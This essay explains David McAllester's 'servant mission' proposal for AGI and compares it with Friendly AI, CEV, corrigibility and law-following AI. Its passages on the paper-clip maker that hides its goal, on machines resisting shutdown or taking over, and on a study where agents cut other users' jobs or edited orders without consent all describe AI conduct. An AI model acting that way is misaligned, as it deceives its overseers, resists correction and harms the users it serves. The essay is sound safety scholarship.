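# David McAllester's "servant mission" proposal for safe artificial general intelligence

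## Friendly AI and McAllester's concern about AGI before 2014

The "servant mission" is a proposal by the American computer scientist David McAllester for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI is a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. In a blog post of August 2014, McAllester suggested that such a machine should have one fixed goal, to serve a particular person. In lectures in 2023 and 2024, he recast the idea as a law that would allow AGI only in this form. With the 2014 post, he joined a debate about how to give a very capable machine goals that people would find acceptable, which had begun more than a decade earlier, mostly outside computer science departments.

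McAllester earned his degrees at MIT and, after posts at Cornell, MIT and AT&T Labs, joined the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) in 2002 as one of its first professors. He retired in September 2025. He is known for his technical work. TTIC's *Dr. David McAllester* highlights a 1991 paper on planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and a 1993 paper on game search that influenced Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. According to TTIC's *Faculty Highlight*, McAllester ranks his work on PAC-Bayesian bounds highest. These theorems limit how much worse a learned rule can do on new data than on its training data.

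### The AAAI panel and the intelligence explosion

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the AAAI, the main professional association for AI researchers, commissioned a study of the field's long-term effects on society. McAllester chaired one of its three focus groups, which AAAI lists as "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines". The panel met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009.

His group's subject included the intelligence explosion, an idea that I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, put forward in the 1960s. A machine more intelligent than any person would also be better at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, which could do the same, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind. Many writers call this the singularity. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile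 enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). The argument depends on each improvement making the next one possible, and in 2009 nobody could show that it would. Intelligence might have a limit, it might grow only through slow experience of the world, or a program that rewrote itself might break.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panelists were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. McAllester's group suggested outreach to explain to the public why scientists felt comfortable. Panelists also wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". McAllester did not share the comfort, and told The New Yorker that it felt like "hubris"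 to claim 99 per cent certainty of being safe for fifty years.

McAllester discussed his expectations that year with the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who wrote up the conversation in *The Singularity* (2009), on the blog Computational Complexity. McAllester named two milestones. The first was "operational sentience", meaning that people can easily converse with computers. He expected people to notice it when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. The second was an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer builds a better version of itself, which then does the same. He thought computers would not be able to do everything humans can until after the second milestone. He would not commit to a date but said it could happen within a couple of decades and would certainly happen eventually. Fortnow disagreed with the premise that humans are a kind of computer and predicted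 that no singularity would ever come.

By November 2009 McAllester had estimated a 10% chance of a singularity within 25 years and a 90% chance within 75. These personal, wide-ranging estimates explain the remark about hubris. If the chance of a singularity within fifty years is at least 10%, anyone who is 99% sure of fifty safe years must believe that at least nine in ten singularities would be harmless, but McAllester thought the event incredibly dangerous.

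On 10 July 2013, John Langford announced on his machine-learning blog, in the post *Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence*, that McAllester was starting a blog of his own. McAllester called it Machine Thoughts and published the servant mission there thirteen months later.

### Why knowledge does not supply goals

Whether a far more capable machine is dangerous depends on its goals. A fundamental goal, which McAllester also calls a mission, is one the machine pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. In *AI Safety*, slides for his autumn 2024 course, McAllester (2024) lists three instrumental goals that would help with almost any fundamental one: staying in operation, obtaining money and power, and having people who will help.

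The standard illustration comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose that a machine's fundamental goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It has a reason to acquire metal and factories, and to prevent anyone from switching it off. Human bodies contain atoms that could be made into paper clips, so the machine also has a reason to kill people even if it does not hate them, according to an exchange published by Econlib (2016). The same passage adds that the machine has a reason to persuade its programmers that it is friendly and to hide its real goal until it is nearly certain of success. This would make it hard to test such a machine before trusting it.

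McAllester uses the term orthogonality for the principle that "truth does not determine goals". Under this principle, great intelligence would not lead a machine to reject making paper clips as a silly goal. Even complete knowledge of metallurgy and human suffering would not determine which of the two it acted on. Better knowledge would improve how the machine pursued its goal without changing the goal itself.

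In the slides, McAllester quotes an objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker argues that stories of this kind imagine a machine clever enough to take over the world yet so stupid that it misunderstands an instruction, when working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. This is a good reply to stories about misunderstanding. It is weaker against the paper-clip maker, which may understand that its designers never meant people to die for paper clips but has no goal that this knowledge would serve. Pinker's point is stronger for a machine that already has the fundamental goal of doing what somebody asks, because understanding the speaker better would then make it behave better. The difficulty is therefore giving the machine that goal in the first place.

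### Yudkowsky's programme

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did most to turn this worry into a research programme, called what it aimed to build "Friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term for AI systems that make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He said that a solution must not depend on the machine having limited intelligence or believing something false, since it would fail once the machine improved. He also said that designers should assume they cannot restrain the machine by force. Under these constraints, safety has to come from the machine's goals.

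His publisher was the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The essay *What I Think, If Not Why* makes the urgency behind its work plain by describing what happens by default when a machine starts to improve itself quickly. In this scenario, researchers with shallow insight have built the machine, its goals drift as it makes haphazard changes to itself, and whatever goals it has when it becomes able to improve itself reliably stay fixed forever. In October 2013, less than a year before McAllester's post, Yudkowsky explained the institute's mission in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He said that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem on its own, so MIRI would do so by gathering people able to map the theoretical problems, raising the money to pay them and holding research workshops.

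Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, uses an example to discuss which goals to give the machine. A man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He wrongly guesses that it is in box A, and asks for that box. Giving him box A would respect his decision without really helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would have asked for if he had known the facts, which here is box B.

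Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a machine would do the same for all of humanity, on questions much harder than the one about boxes. The machine starts from a model of each person's mind, possibly a complete readout of the brain. It works out what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish they were, and had matured further in the company of others. Some of this goes well beyond correcting factual mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and gives a high-minded reason. The model shows that the reason is a cover for hatred, that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified if he had less hatred. Killing Steve is therefore Fred's decision but not part of his volition.

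Extrapolations like these can be unreliable, and Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how unreliable they are. "Spread" is how unpredictable the person's future wish is. "Muddle" is how much that wish contradicts itself, as with somebody who would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today.

The machine then compares the results across people and looks for coherence, which means strong agreement among many volitions that are neither muddled nor spread out, with no strong opposition. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled preference of 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing something about. If the results are too chaotic, the machine should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. If people coherently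 want a different procedure, CEV replaces itself with that procedure, and if they want no such machine, it switches itself off. Yudkowsky regarded CEV as a way of asking humanity for a solution, and only as a starting point.

Much of this was provisional even in 2004. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky makes his rules about agreement optional and describes the central operation, which takes in a brain state and returns a volition, as "something complicated". CEV specifies what a machine should compute but includes no program for computing it, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that the technical challenge might be too hard.

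### Commandments, genies and Asimov's robots

A short list of commands would be much simpler, but Yudkowsky uses some simple mathematics to explain why he thought it would fail. Let U(x) measure how good an outcome x is by human standards, and treat it as a sum of separate human concerns, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x). The number of terms is only illustrative, and Yudkowsky concedes that human psychology does not really use such functions. Now suppose ten commandments give the machine rough copies of the first ten terms, V₁(x) to V₁₀(x). The copies will be slightly wrong, but the larger problem is that the machine's calculation leaves out the other 235 terms, so the machine will sacrifice any amount of them for the slightest gain on the ten it has. Such a machine might keep everyone from harm by taking away their liberty.

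Yudkowsky also thought that people who proposed lists of principles were imagining a human listener. "Do not harm people" works on an attentive student because the student already has the hundreds of drives that give the sentence its ordinary meaning, and a mind built from scratch has none of them. The chosen principles might also be wrong, and the mistake would be permanent because a machine that maximizes a fixed function has a reason to stop anyone from changing that function. This argument counts against any single fixed goal, including McAllester's, though a goal of fulfilling requests at least lets the person ask for something different later.

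In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky imagines giving Fred something close to a servant, a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous but grants it if he insists. Yudkowsky did not think this would be helping Fred, and he saw little moral difference between killing someone with a genie and killing them with a bullet. But he thought a human friend should accept Fred's decision if Fred had heard the friend's argument and still disagreed, because people extrapolate one another's wishes badly and like to meddle. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and McAllester is over whether an artificial servant is more like the genie or the friend.

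The best-known list of commands for machines comes from Isaac Asimov's robot stories. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey orders from human beings unless they conflict with that first law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the other two. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a flat ban on killing is instinctively appealing, since any exception looks like a loophole that someone could misuse. McAllester mentions the laws in one line of his 2024 slides, which says that his scheme "seems clearer" than either Asimov's laws or CEV. He does not argue the point there, but one could argue that the first law requires a robot to judge what would harm anybody at all, and CEV requires a model of everybody, whereas a machine can receive one person's request directly. McAllester's servant also answers to one named person,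 while Asimov's robots take orders from people in general and put everyone's safety ahead of those orders.

McAllester says that the alignment problem, taken narrowly, is equivalent to the principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal but has an interest the principal does not share. His example is a client who hires a lawyer for a legal dispute. The lawyer is on the client's side and may be very good, but bills by the hour and so gains if the dispute drags on. Extra skill will not remove this conflict of interest, and may only help the lawyer prolong the case less obviously.

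Framed as a principal-agent problem, AI safety is a much smaller problem than the one Yudkowsky set himself. The agent only needs to have no interests that compete with its principal's, so nobody has to work out what humanity would want after long reflection. But Friendly AI was supposed to be good for everyone. Such an agent is good first for its principal, and its loyalty may not reassure others, just as a lawyer's loyalty to a client does not reassure the other party in a dispute.

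## The 2014 proposal: a machine whose only goal is to serve

McAllester published the post "Friendly AI and the Servant Mission" on Machine Thoughts on 10 August 2014. McAllester (2023) later worded the servant's goal as "within the law, pursue fulfilling the expressed requests of X", where X is the person served, in the lecture *I. The MathZero Project II. AI Safety, AI Architectures, and AI Consciousness*.

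### An era of safe machines

McAllester argued in the 2014 post that researchers would be able to test the servant mission before machines became dangerous. He thought it likely that within a decade machines would be capable of "compelling conversation" about the everyday events people discuss over dinner. He expected this long before machines could program themselves and set off an intelligence explosion. Early AGI, he argued, would be safe because it would not be intelligent enough to be dangerous. It would also be "an excellent test bed" for the servant mission and other approaches to Friendly AI, presumably because a machine that can talk about ordinary life can also take requests about it. He said that an era of safe AGI would give people time to think about the more dangerous eras after it.

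The forecast about conversation came true early. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and well before August 2024 anyone with a web browser could talk to a machine about everyday subjects. McAllester's expectation about the order of events has held up less well, because the models that learned to converse learned to program at about the same time. His 2024 slides use a request for a Python script that sorts byte strings as an example of an ordinary instruction. Writing a short script is much easier than redesigning oneself, but "long before" now looks optimistic.

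The chatbots of 2024 were also an imperfect test bed. McAllester describes them as servants without goals of their own. Each instruction gave them what he calls an ephemeral goal, which they achieved by typing one response. The servant mission is a persistent goal, which a machine pursues consistently through many rounds of interaction, as a negotiator does when working towards a contract. A chatbot that answers well is therefore good evidence that machines can understand requests, but weak evidence that one would stay loyal through months of work. Developers have since built agents on these models that carry a task through many steps. These agents are a better test, but they are also less obviously safe.

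In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky judged that a machine's leap in capability would probably be fast by human standards, but added that his argument would still hold if the leap took two years. He thought the range from a week to a century, about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ processor steps, was narrow, so a pace that people could comfortably follow would be something of a coincidence. A sudden leap would not by itself refute McAllester, whose safe era comes before it. The more serious disagreement is over whether success with weak machines is good evidence about strong ones. Yudkowsky doubted this in the 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, and MIRI's *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* also questions it.

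### One master or all of humanity

The servant has one master, and other people's wishes affect it only through the law or through the master's own concern for them. Suppose that Fred, the man in Yudkowsky's essay, has a servant and hates Steve. The servant would refuse to kill Steve, because murder is illegal, but it would help Fred drive him out of business by lawful means, even if Steve objected. CEV would count Steve's volition as well as Fred's, because it takes everyone's volition into account. McAllester's proposal therefore avoids the hardest part of CEV, which is weighing one group's strong preference against another group's weak one.

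The servant also works from what Fred says. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it contains the diamond he wants, which is in box B. A machine following CEV would act on his wish for the diamond. A servant could tell Fred about his mistake, but would have to give him box A if he still wanted it. The advantage is that everyone can know what Fred asked for, while nobody, including Fred, could check a calculation of what he would have asked for if he were wiser. This is probably much of what McAllester means when he calls the mission clearer than CEV.

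According to the 2023 lecture, the mission "transfers moral responsibility" from the machine to its master. Yudkowsky's remark that killing with a genie is little different from killing with a bullet supports this view. Under CEV nobody gives the order, so if the machine did something terrible there would be no master to blame, only the people who built it or humanity in general. But a servant, unlike a bullet, chooses its own methods. If Fred asks for a cheaper supplier and the servant finds one through a lawful manoeuvre that bankrupts a village, Fred did not choose the manoeuvre and may not have been able to foresee it. McAllester's claim covers this case only if a master takes on responsibility for the servant's methods as well as its aims.

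McAllester also says, without arguing the point, that his scheme preserves human free will. He probably reasons that a servant waits for requests, so people keep making their own decisions, including bad ones, while CEV might act on wishes that nobody has yet had. CEV's provision for switching itself off protects only humanity's collective choice, so Fred alone could not tell CEV to stop. He could tell his own servant to stop, although Steve could not stop Fred's servant.

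### Genies, tasks and off switches

Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI seems to have answered McAllester's post directly, but they did consider obedient machines under other names. Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Task-directed AGI* describes an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. Bostrom calls such a machine a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own.

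Yudkowsky thought the genie might be easier to make safe. It can ask its user questions before and during a task, if it notices an ambiguity. Its designers can also limit its abilities. *Task AGI*, the Alignment Forum's copy of the article, explains that limited tasks do not require the most powerful machine possible, while a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could.

Like a task-directed AGI, McAllester's servant takes orders, but his wording doesn't limit their scope. X may ask for a sandwich or to become the richest person alive, and the second request could take any amount of effort. A task-directed AGI gets part of its safety from the limited scope of its tasks, whereas McAllester relies on the law and the servant's loyalty to X.

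MIRI's researchers used the word "corrigibility" for a machine's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off, even when its goal gives it a reason to resist. In one of their examples, a machine's only goal is to fill a cauldron. It cannot do that while it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the suspend button. In MIRI's *AI Alignment* talk at Stanford, Yudkowsky was still presenting open technical problems in giving machines acceptable goals. A servant might seem automatically corrigible, because "stop" is itself a request.

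### A request for more sales

An old objection to obedient machines is that they would do what people say instead of what they mean. The alignment researcher Seth Herd gives an example in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024). A boss asks for higher sales of one of the company's models. The easiest way might be to take customers from the company's other model, which would fulfil the request literally but leave the boss no better off.

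In a passage that McAllester quotes in 2024, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wrote the book *Human Compatible*, explains that this kind of mistake happens because the goals a machine knows about "do not constitute the entirety of human concerns". In this case, the machine knows that the boss wants to sell more of one model, but nobody has told it that she also cares about the other. A human employee would probably avoid the mistake. Russell says this is because people care about one another's preferences and know that they do not know all of them.

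McAllester sets this passage beside Pinker's answer that a machine able to plan a successful sales campaign would surely realise that the boss does not want to wreck her other product. Pinker regards balancing conflicting goals as part of intelligence, so he thinks engineers could not accidentally leave it out of an intelligent machine. Richard Loosemore had gone further in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He argued that the machines in these disaster stories are logically incoherent, and that a real one would probably detect the incoherence in its own design and modify itself to become more stable and probably safer.

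The usual reply, which also applied to the paper-clip maker, is that a machine can understand a wish without being motivated by it. If the engineers built the sales machine to maximize the number of units sold, it may predict that the boss will be furious but carry on anyway, because her fury does not reduce the count. It also has no reason to treat the gap between its goal and her intention as a fault to repair. Loosemore's argument seems weakest on this point.

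The rejoinder was more worrying because designers have to give a machine its goal before it becomes very intelligent. If the machine cannot yet understand them, they must specify the goal more crudely. Once mature, the machine would understand their mistake but keep the mistaken goal. Bostrom seems to have assumed this order of events. A commenter on *Varieties of doom* infers from a passage by Bostrom that he did not expect AIs to understand the goals people gave them until they were superintelligent.

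Language models reversed the order, since they could understand people while still nowhere near superintelligent. Herd estimated in 2024 that they understood what people meant more than 90% of the time. This supports McAllester's idea of a safe era, when machines can understand people but cannot overpower them. Designers can now refer to "what the boss meant" in a goal and expect the machine to understand roughly what that is, but they still have to make the machine pursue it. At 90% accuracy, a servant that received twenty requests a day would still misread about two of them.

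McAllester's use of the word "expressed" also raises a difficulty. To interpret the boss's request properly, the machine has to consider what she values, and the more it does so, the closer it comes to extrapolating her volition. A servant that understood her values perfectly and acted on all their implications would be hard to distinguish from one that shared them.

### Instructions as an easier target

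Herd keeps the two apart by having the machine check. He calls the goal "do what I mean and check", and seems to have arrived at it independently of McAllester. His model is a good employee who, when first asked to prepare a report, repeats back which report it is, where the information will come from and when it will be ready. Even if the employee is certain that his boss deeply wants a holiday, he does not clear her calendar for a month without asking. He uses his knowledge of her to interpret her instructions and leaves the decisions to her.

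Herd argues that this is an easier target than human values because nobody has to settle what a good far future looks like before switching the machine on. People can also ask it how it would interpret various commands and retrain it if they dislike the answers, so a roughly obedient machine can help make itself more obedient. This takes time. Herd expects months or years between near-human and superhuman machines, and concedes that the scheme might be unworkable if the transition were much faster. His case and McAllester's therefore depend on much the same assumption about how quickly machines will improve.

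In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that safe instruction-following tolerates much more error than optimizing the long-term future extremely hard. An extreme optimizer needs almost exactly the right values, because harder optimization magnifies any error, whereas safe instruction-following aims to avoid giving machines such long-term ambitions. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith also points out that sabotage or an attempt to take over the world would flagrantly violate most reasonable instructions.

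These arguments help McAllester only if his servant does not try to maximize the requests it fulfills. According to Herd, a servant that did might kill its master after the first instruction so that nobody could interrupt the work, or take over the world to have the most power to carry out later commands. McAllester's clause about the law forbids both, but then the proposal's safety depends mostly on that clause. Such a servant would still have a reason to look for lawful ways to make itself hard to interrupt.

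A machine built to follow instructions can still have a reason to resist an order to stop. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd considers a machine whose top priority is its latest instruction. If the boss tries to cancel the sales campaign, her new order would prevent the machine from completing the old one, so it has a reason to keep the new order from getting through. Designers could instead make its top priority whatever she asks for next, but then it has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't follow her next instruction if it is switched off. Herd suggests a ranked list of standing orders: shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, and only then carry out the last one. He admits that this feels like a clumsy hack. McAllester's wording has no such ranking, so someone would have to add one.

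By 2025 Herd thought instruction-following was harder than he had believed a year earlier, though still probably easier than aligning a machine with human values, and more likely to be what developers try. He thought Max Harms's proposal to make corrigibility the machine's single target was probably better in principle but less likely to be adopted. The remaining problems include what a servant should do if its master dies and how it can recognise an impostor. Naming one person as master at least avoids conflicting orders from within a group. Herd disagrees sharply with McAllester about how many people should control AGI. He wants very few, because he fears what many competing masters would do with it.

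### A helper more powerful than its master

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, objects to obedient superintelligence even if it works. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts from Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to take account of the other's interests, even if it never does. A dog with a kind owner may run about all day, but it is not free, because it can do so only while the owner allows it. Sparrow argues that people living alongside a benevolent superintelligence would be in the same position.

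Sparrow considers a reply that closely fits McAllester's servant, in which the machine might act as an executive and leave the legislating to people, asking what they want and then doing it. He accepts that AI can be a useful tool in this way, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can check it when they are not persuaded, in the last resort by overthrowing whoever holds it. Citizens can do that to a government, but not to a machine clever enough to defeat every attempt to restrain it, so the machine's master would be relying on its continued wish to obey. Building it so that it could never want to disobey might solve this, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and locking in its motives would make any mistake in them permanent.

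How far this counts against McAllester depends partly on what freedom is. If people are free as long as nobody actually stops them, they lose no freedom by having a perfectly loyal servant, however powerful. The objection is also weaker against the early machines of McAllester's safe era, which people could still switch off. But Sparrow writes about humanity as a whole, and when a servant has only one master, Pettit's test also applies between individuals. Even if Fred's servant never disobeys him, Steve has to live near a man who commands a superintelligence, and he must rely on the law and whatever power he has of his own for protection.

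## The 2023–2024 version: one lawful AI servant for each person

In a lecture on 10 November 2023, McAllester proposed that everyone should have a servant AGI and that the law should allow no other kind of AGI. He called such a machine a personal advobot, an AI advocate for one particular person, and the rule the advobot restriction. The restriction would make it illegal to build an AGI with any goal other than the one he had recommended to AGI builders in 2014.

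In his slides for autumn 2024, McAllester renamed the advobot a personal AI servant and the rule the servant protocol. The mission stayed the same, but he added that the master should be legally responsible for the servant's actions, that servants may not own property or enter into contracts, and that masters should have access to their servants' thoughts. He also dropped his 2023 legal definitions of AGI and consciousness.

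### The mission and the definition of AGI

The servant's mission is "within the law, pursue fulfilling the expressed requests of X". "Within the law" limits the rest of the mission, so the servant should refuse an illegal request, however much X would gain from it. "Pursue" makes the goal persistent, and "expressed requests" ties it to what X has asked for. X stands for one person's name, so different people's servants would have missions that differ only in the name.

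A law that restricts AGI has to say what AGI is. In 2023 McAllester suggested that the term should cover any non-biological computational system with six abilities, each at least at the level of a normal person:

1. It can converse about topics familiar to most people.
2. It understands counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise) and the consequences of actions, and it keeps track of the state of the world.
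3. It understands other people's mental states as part of that changing world.
4. It can pursue goals through actions, such as telling people things, asking them to do things, making financial transactions and filing legal documents.
5. It has unspoken thoughts, which it remembers and can use to plan or to understand things better.
6. It remembers what it hears, reads, says and thinks.

A system counts as AGI only if it meets all six conditions, which leaves a loophole. A company could build a brilliant planner and trader that forgets its unspoken thoughts after each task. That system would fall outside the definition, so the company could give it any goal. The 2024 slides leave the meaning of "AGI" to the courts, which already interpret hard terms such as "intent" and "assault". Judges could close loopholes case by case, but usually only after a company had built the system and someone had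 sued.

### Two servants negotiate a lease

McAllester gives contract negotiation as an example of a persistent goal. Suppose Steve owns an empty shop and Fred wants to open a bakery in it. Fred would pay up to $3,000 a month and Steve would accept as little as $2,400, but each tells his limit only to his own servant. Any rent between those figures leaves both men better off than no lease, so the servants are negotiating how to divide $600 a month. Fred's servant offers $2,300 and points to the rents of similar shops. Steve's servant asks for $3,200 after learning that Fred must leave his current premises in six weeks. The servants settle on $2,700 with the first month free.

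Fred's servant may keep his limit secret, but it may not invent a rival landlord if the law counts that as fraud. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people should be able to cancel a bad contract if a lawless AI agent induced them to make it. Servants cannot enter into contracts, so the lease is between Fred and Steve, and Steve sues Fred if the rent is late. McAllester does not say whether a servant may sign in its master's name. He probably means only that it cannot be a party itself, because a servant that could not sign for its master could not even buy flour online.

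One machine working for both men would know both limits and could find a deal at once, but it would then have to decide who deserved the $600. With two servants, nobody has to decide that. This is much of the protocol's appeal for McAllester, who says that people, countries and politicians could go on negotiating as usual, with their servants' help.

### Steering the servants by changing the law

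McAllester's first safeguard is that society can control every servant at once by changing the law. If a legislature banned a certain hidden fee, every servant would immediately stop charging it, without the inspectors or fines used to enforce laws on people.

O'Keefe and colleagues defend a similar design, "law-following AI", which is loyal to its principal but refuses to break the law for them. They contrast it with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would not be worthwhile. The idea has a basis in agency law, which governs people who act for others. An agent has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction and is personally liable for obeying one. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read statutes and look up changes to them, whereas legal scholars used to assume that programmers would have to translate statutes into code. This makes a goal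 containing the words "within the law" much more practical than it was in 2014.

They are more cautious than McAllester about how broadly to require AI agents to obey the law. They think it matters most that agents follow core criminal, constitutional and tort law, and they are unsure whether the requirement is justified outside high-stakes settings such as government. They also expect many people to want henchmen, since every legal constraint limits what an agent can do for its principal. They therefore consider requiring proof of lawfulness before an agent takes a sensitive job, and computer chips that run only certified agents. McAllester's proposal would need this kind of enforcement, because even one henchman would have an advantage over millions of lawful servants.

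A servant that obeys the law perfectly can still do harm that the law allows. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier's example of an AI that knows all the world's laws and financial data and has the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find new loopholes, some of them beyond human comprehension. A servant whose master asks for as much money as possible has almost the same goal. Acts that are harmless individually can also do harm when many servants perform them. If a million servants each reserve five restaurant tables and cancel four of them an hour before dinner, they may break no law, but they would put many restaurants out of business. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that existing law did not anticipate small decisions by billions of AI agents. A legislature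 could ban such reservations once it noticed the problem, but by then the servants might have found another harmful practice that was still legal.

Kolt's preferred remedy is an agent that treats the law as a standard for its own conduct and respects the law's purpose as well as its letter. Nobody yet knows how to build such an agent reliably, and McAllester's wording does not require one. An agent that often refused lawful requests because they violated the spirit of a statute would also fulfill the servant role less well.

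Where the law is unclear, the servant could predict how a court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues find this attractive but note that some questions never reach a court, and that the servant must not factor in the chance of bribing the judge. They also worry that a single judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every agent at once, and suggest giving such cases to a randomly chosen panel of judges.

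Unjust laws are a more serious problem for McAllester's proposal. In the United States of the 1850s, hiding a person who had escaped from slavery was a crime, so a lawful servant would have refused to help. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. Kolt makes a related point about enforcement, which has always been patchy. If AI agents caught every offence, people could no longer resist a bad law by breaking it, and might be punished before they could challenge it in court. The safeguard also gives control of the servants to whoever controls the legislature, which in a dictatorship is one person.

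The servants may also help to write the law. According to Kolt, a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated it will do so nationally. Kolt fears that AI agents will write lenient rules for themselves. A true servant has no interests of its own, so the danger in McAllester's scheme is mostly that legislators and lobbyists will draft laws for private advantage, as they already do, but with much more capable help. But Kolt also expects most agents to run on a few underlying models. If the servants of the legislator, the lobbyist and the judge all share a model, they will tend to share its biases and mistakes, even though they have different masters.

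### Holding the master responsible

Making the master legally responsible gives Fred a reason to supervise his servant. The difficulty is again harm he could not have foreseen. Suppose he asks the servant to cut the bakery's energy bill, and it adjusts the ovens in a way that starts a fire next door. In a negligence case, the neighbour would normally have to show that Fred failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that AI developers should not escape liability merely because the harm came about in a novel or obscure way. McAllester's rule names only the master, who usually knows much less about the machine than its developer.

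The law could instead treat Fred like an employer, who must pay for wrongs that employees commit in their work. This doctrine applies only if the employee has committed a wrong, and AIs currently have no legal duties to breach. O'Keefe and colleagues would solve this by making AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. This status would suit McAllester's servant well. If the servant broke the law, Fred would pay, because the servant owns nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues would also require developers to build lawful agents, which seems a sensible addition.

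*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) advises against applying agency law directly to software and instead treats it as a list of harms to prevent. One concern on the list is that outsiders such as Steve need to know whether Fred's servant had authority to agree to a term, like a free month's rent, before they rely on it. Liability also does little to deter a master who has no money or whose servant hides its offences from him.

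### Do many servants limit anyone's power?

McAllester expects the servants to be adversaries to the extent that the people they serve are, and thinks this will limit any one person's power. If Fred's servant tries to cheat Steve, Steve has a capable servant of his own to protect him.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured that drawback with five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each of its 77 scenarios, several users had to share something scarce: a computing budget, a queue for merging changes into a piece of software, a full clinic calendar, or a group order or booking. The paper compared using one agent (the "coordinator") for all the users with using a separate agent for each user. The separate agents could message one another in some runs but not in others.

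The teams of separate agents did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With the computing budget, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value as coordinator, 30% as a team that could talk and 7% as a team that could not. Larger teams tended to stall. Among agents running Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, the gap was much wider for some models when information was scattered. When the facts about an urgent patient arrived in several calls, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 92.6% of the time as coordinator and 56.9% as a team. When they came in one call, the figures were 96.8% and 92.8%. Teams of Claude Opus 5 trailed the same model as coordinator by 12 to 14 percentage points either way. In most of the scattered-fact cases they missed, some agent had all the facts by the end, but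 none had booked the patient in time.

The group bookings most resemble everyday life with personal servants. One user made a request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. That user's message nearly always went out in time, but the agent that placed the order often had not seen it yet. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, some agent also edited the order against the request, for instance by removing the dish.

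McAllester claims that having many servants would limit power, not that it would be efficient, so none of this refutes him. A coordinator that runs everybody's budget, calendar and dinner is the concentration of control he wants to avoid. But some of the results do concern power. In the scenario with the shared computing budget, agents running the OpenAI and Alibaba models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A personal servant therefore offers little protection if the rules let other servants interfere.

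When Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic agents firmer instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on what they heard, the success rate for teams of Claude Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. In the computing-budget task, teams serving four or eight users did better than the coordinator when they had a lead agent told to rank jobs by value. Under McAllester's protocol, the lead would have to be somebody's servant, perhaps the laboratory manager's, and the other users would have to agree to follow it. Paliskara and colleagues warn that agents serving different people will not always have a lead or extra guidance when they meet.

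### Companies, armies and computing power

McAllester thinks people will inevitably use AIs with persistent goals, because a company run by one will make more money and an army under AI generals will fight better. But each servant serves a person X, and companies and armies are not people. The obvious solution is for the chief executive's servant to run the company. That servant would be loyal to the executive and not to the shareholders, so if she asked for a lawful way to raise her own pay at their expense, it would find one. The principal-agent problem between owners and managers would remain, and the manager would be much more capable.

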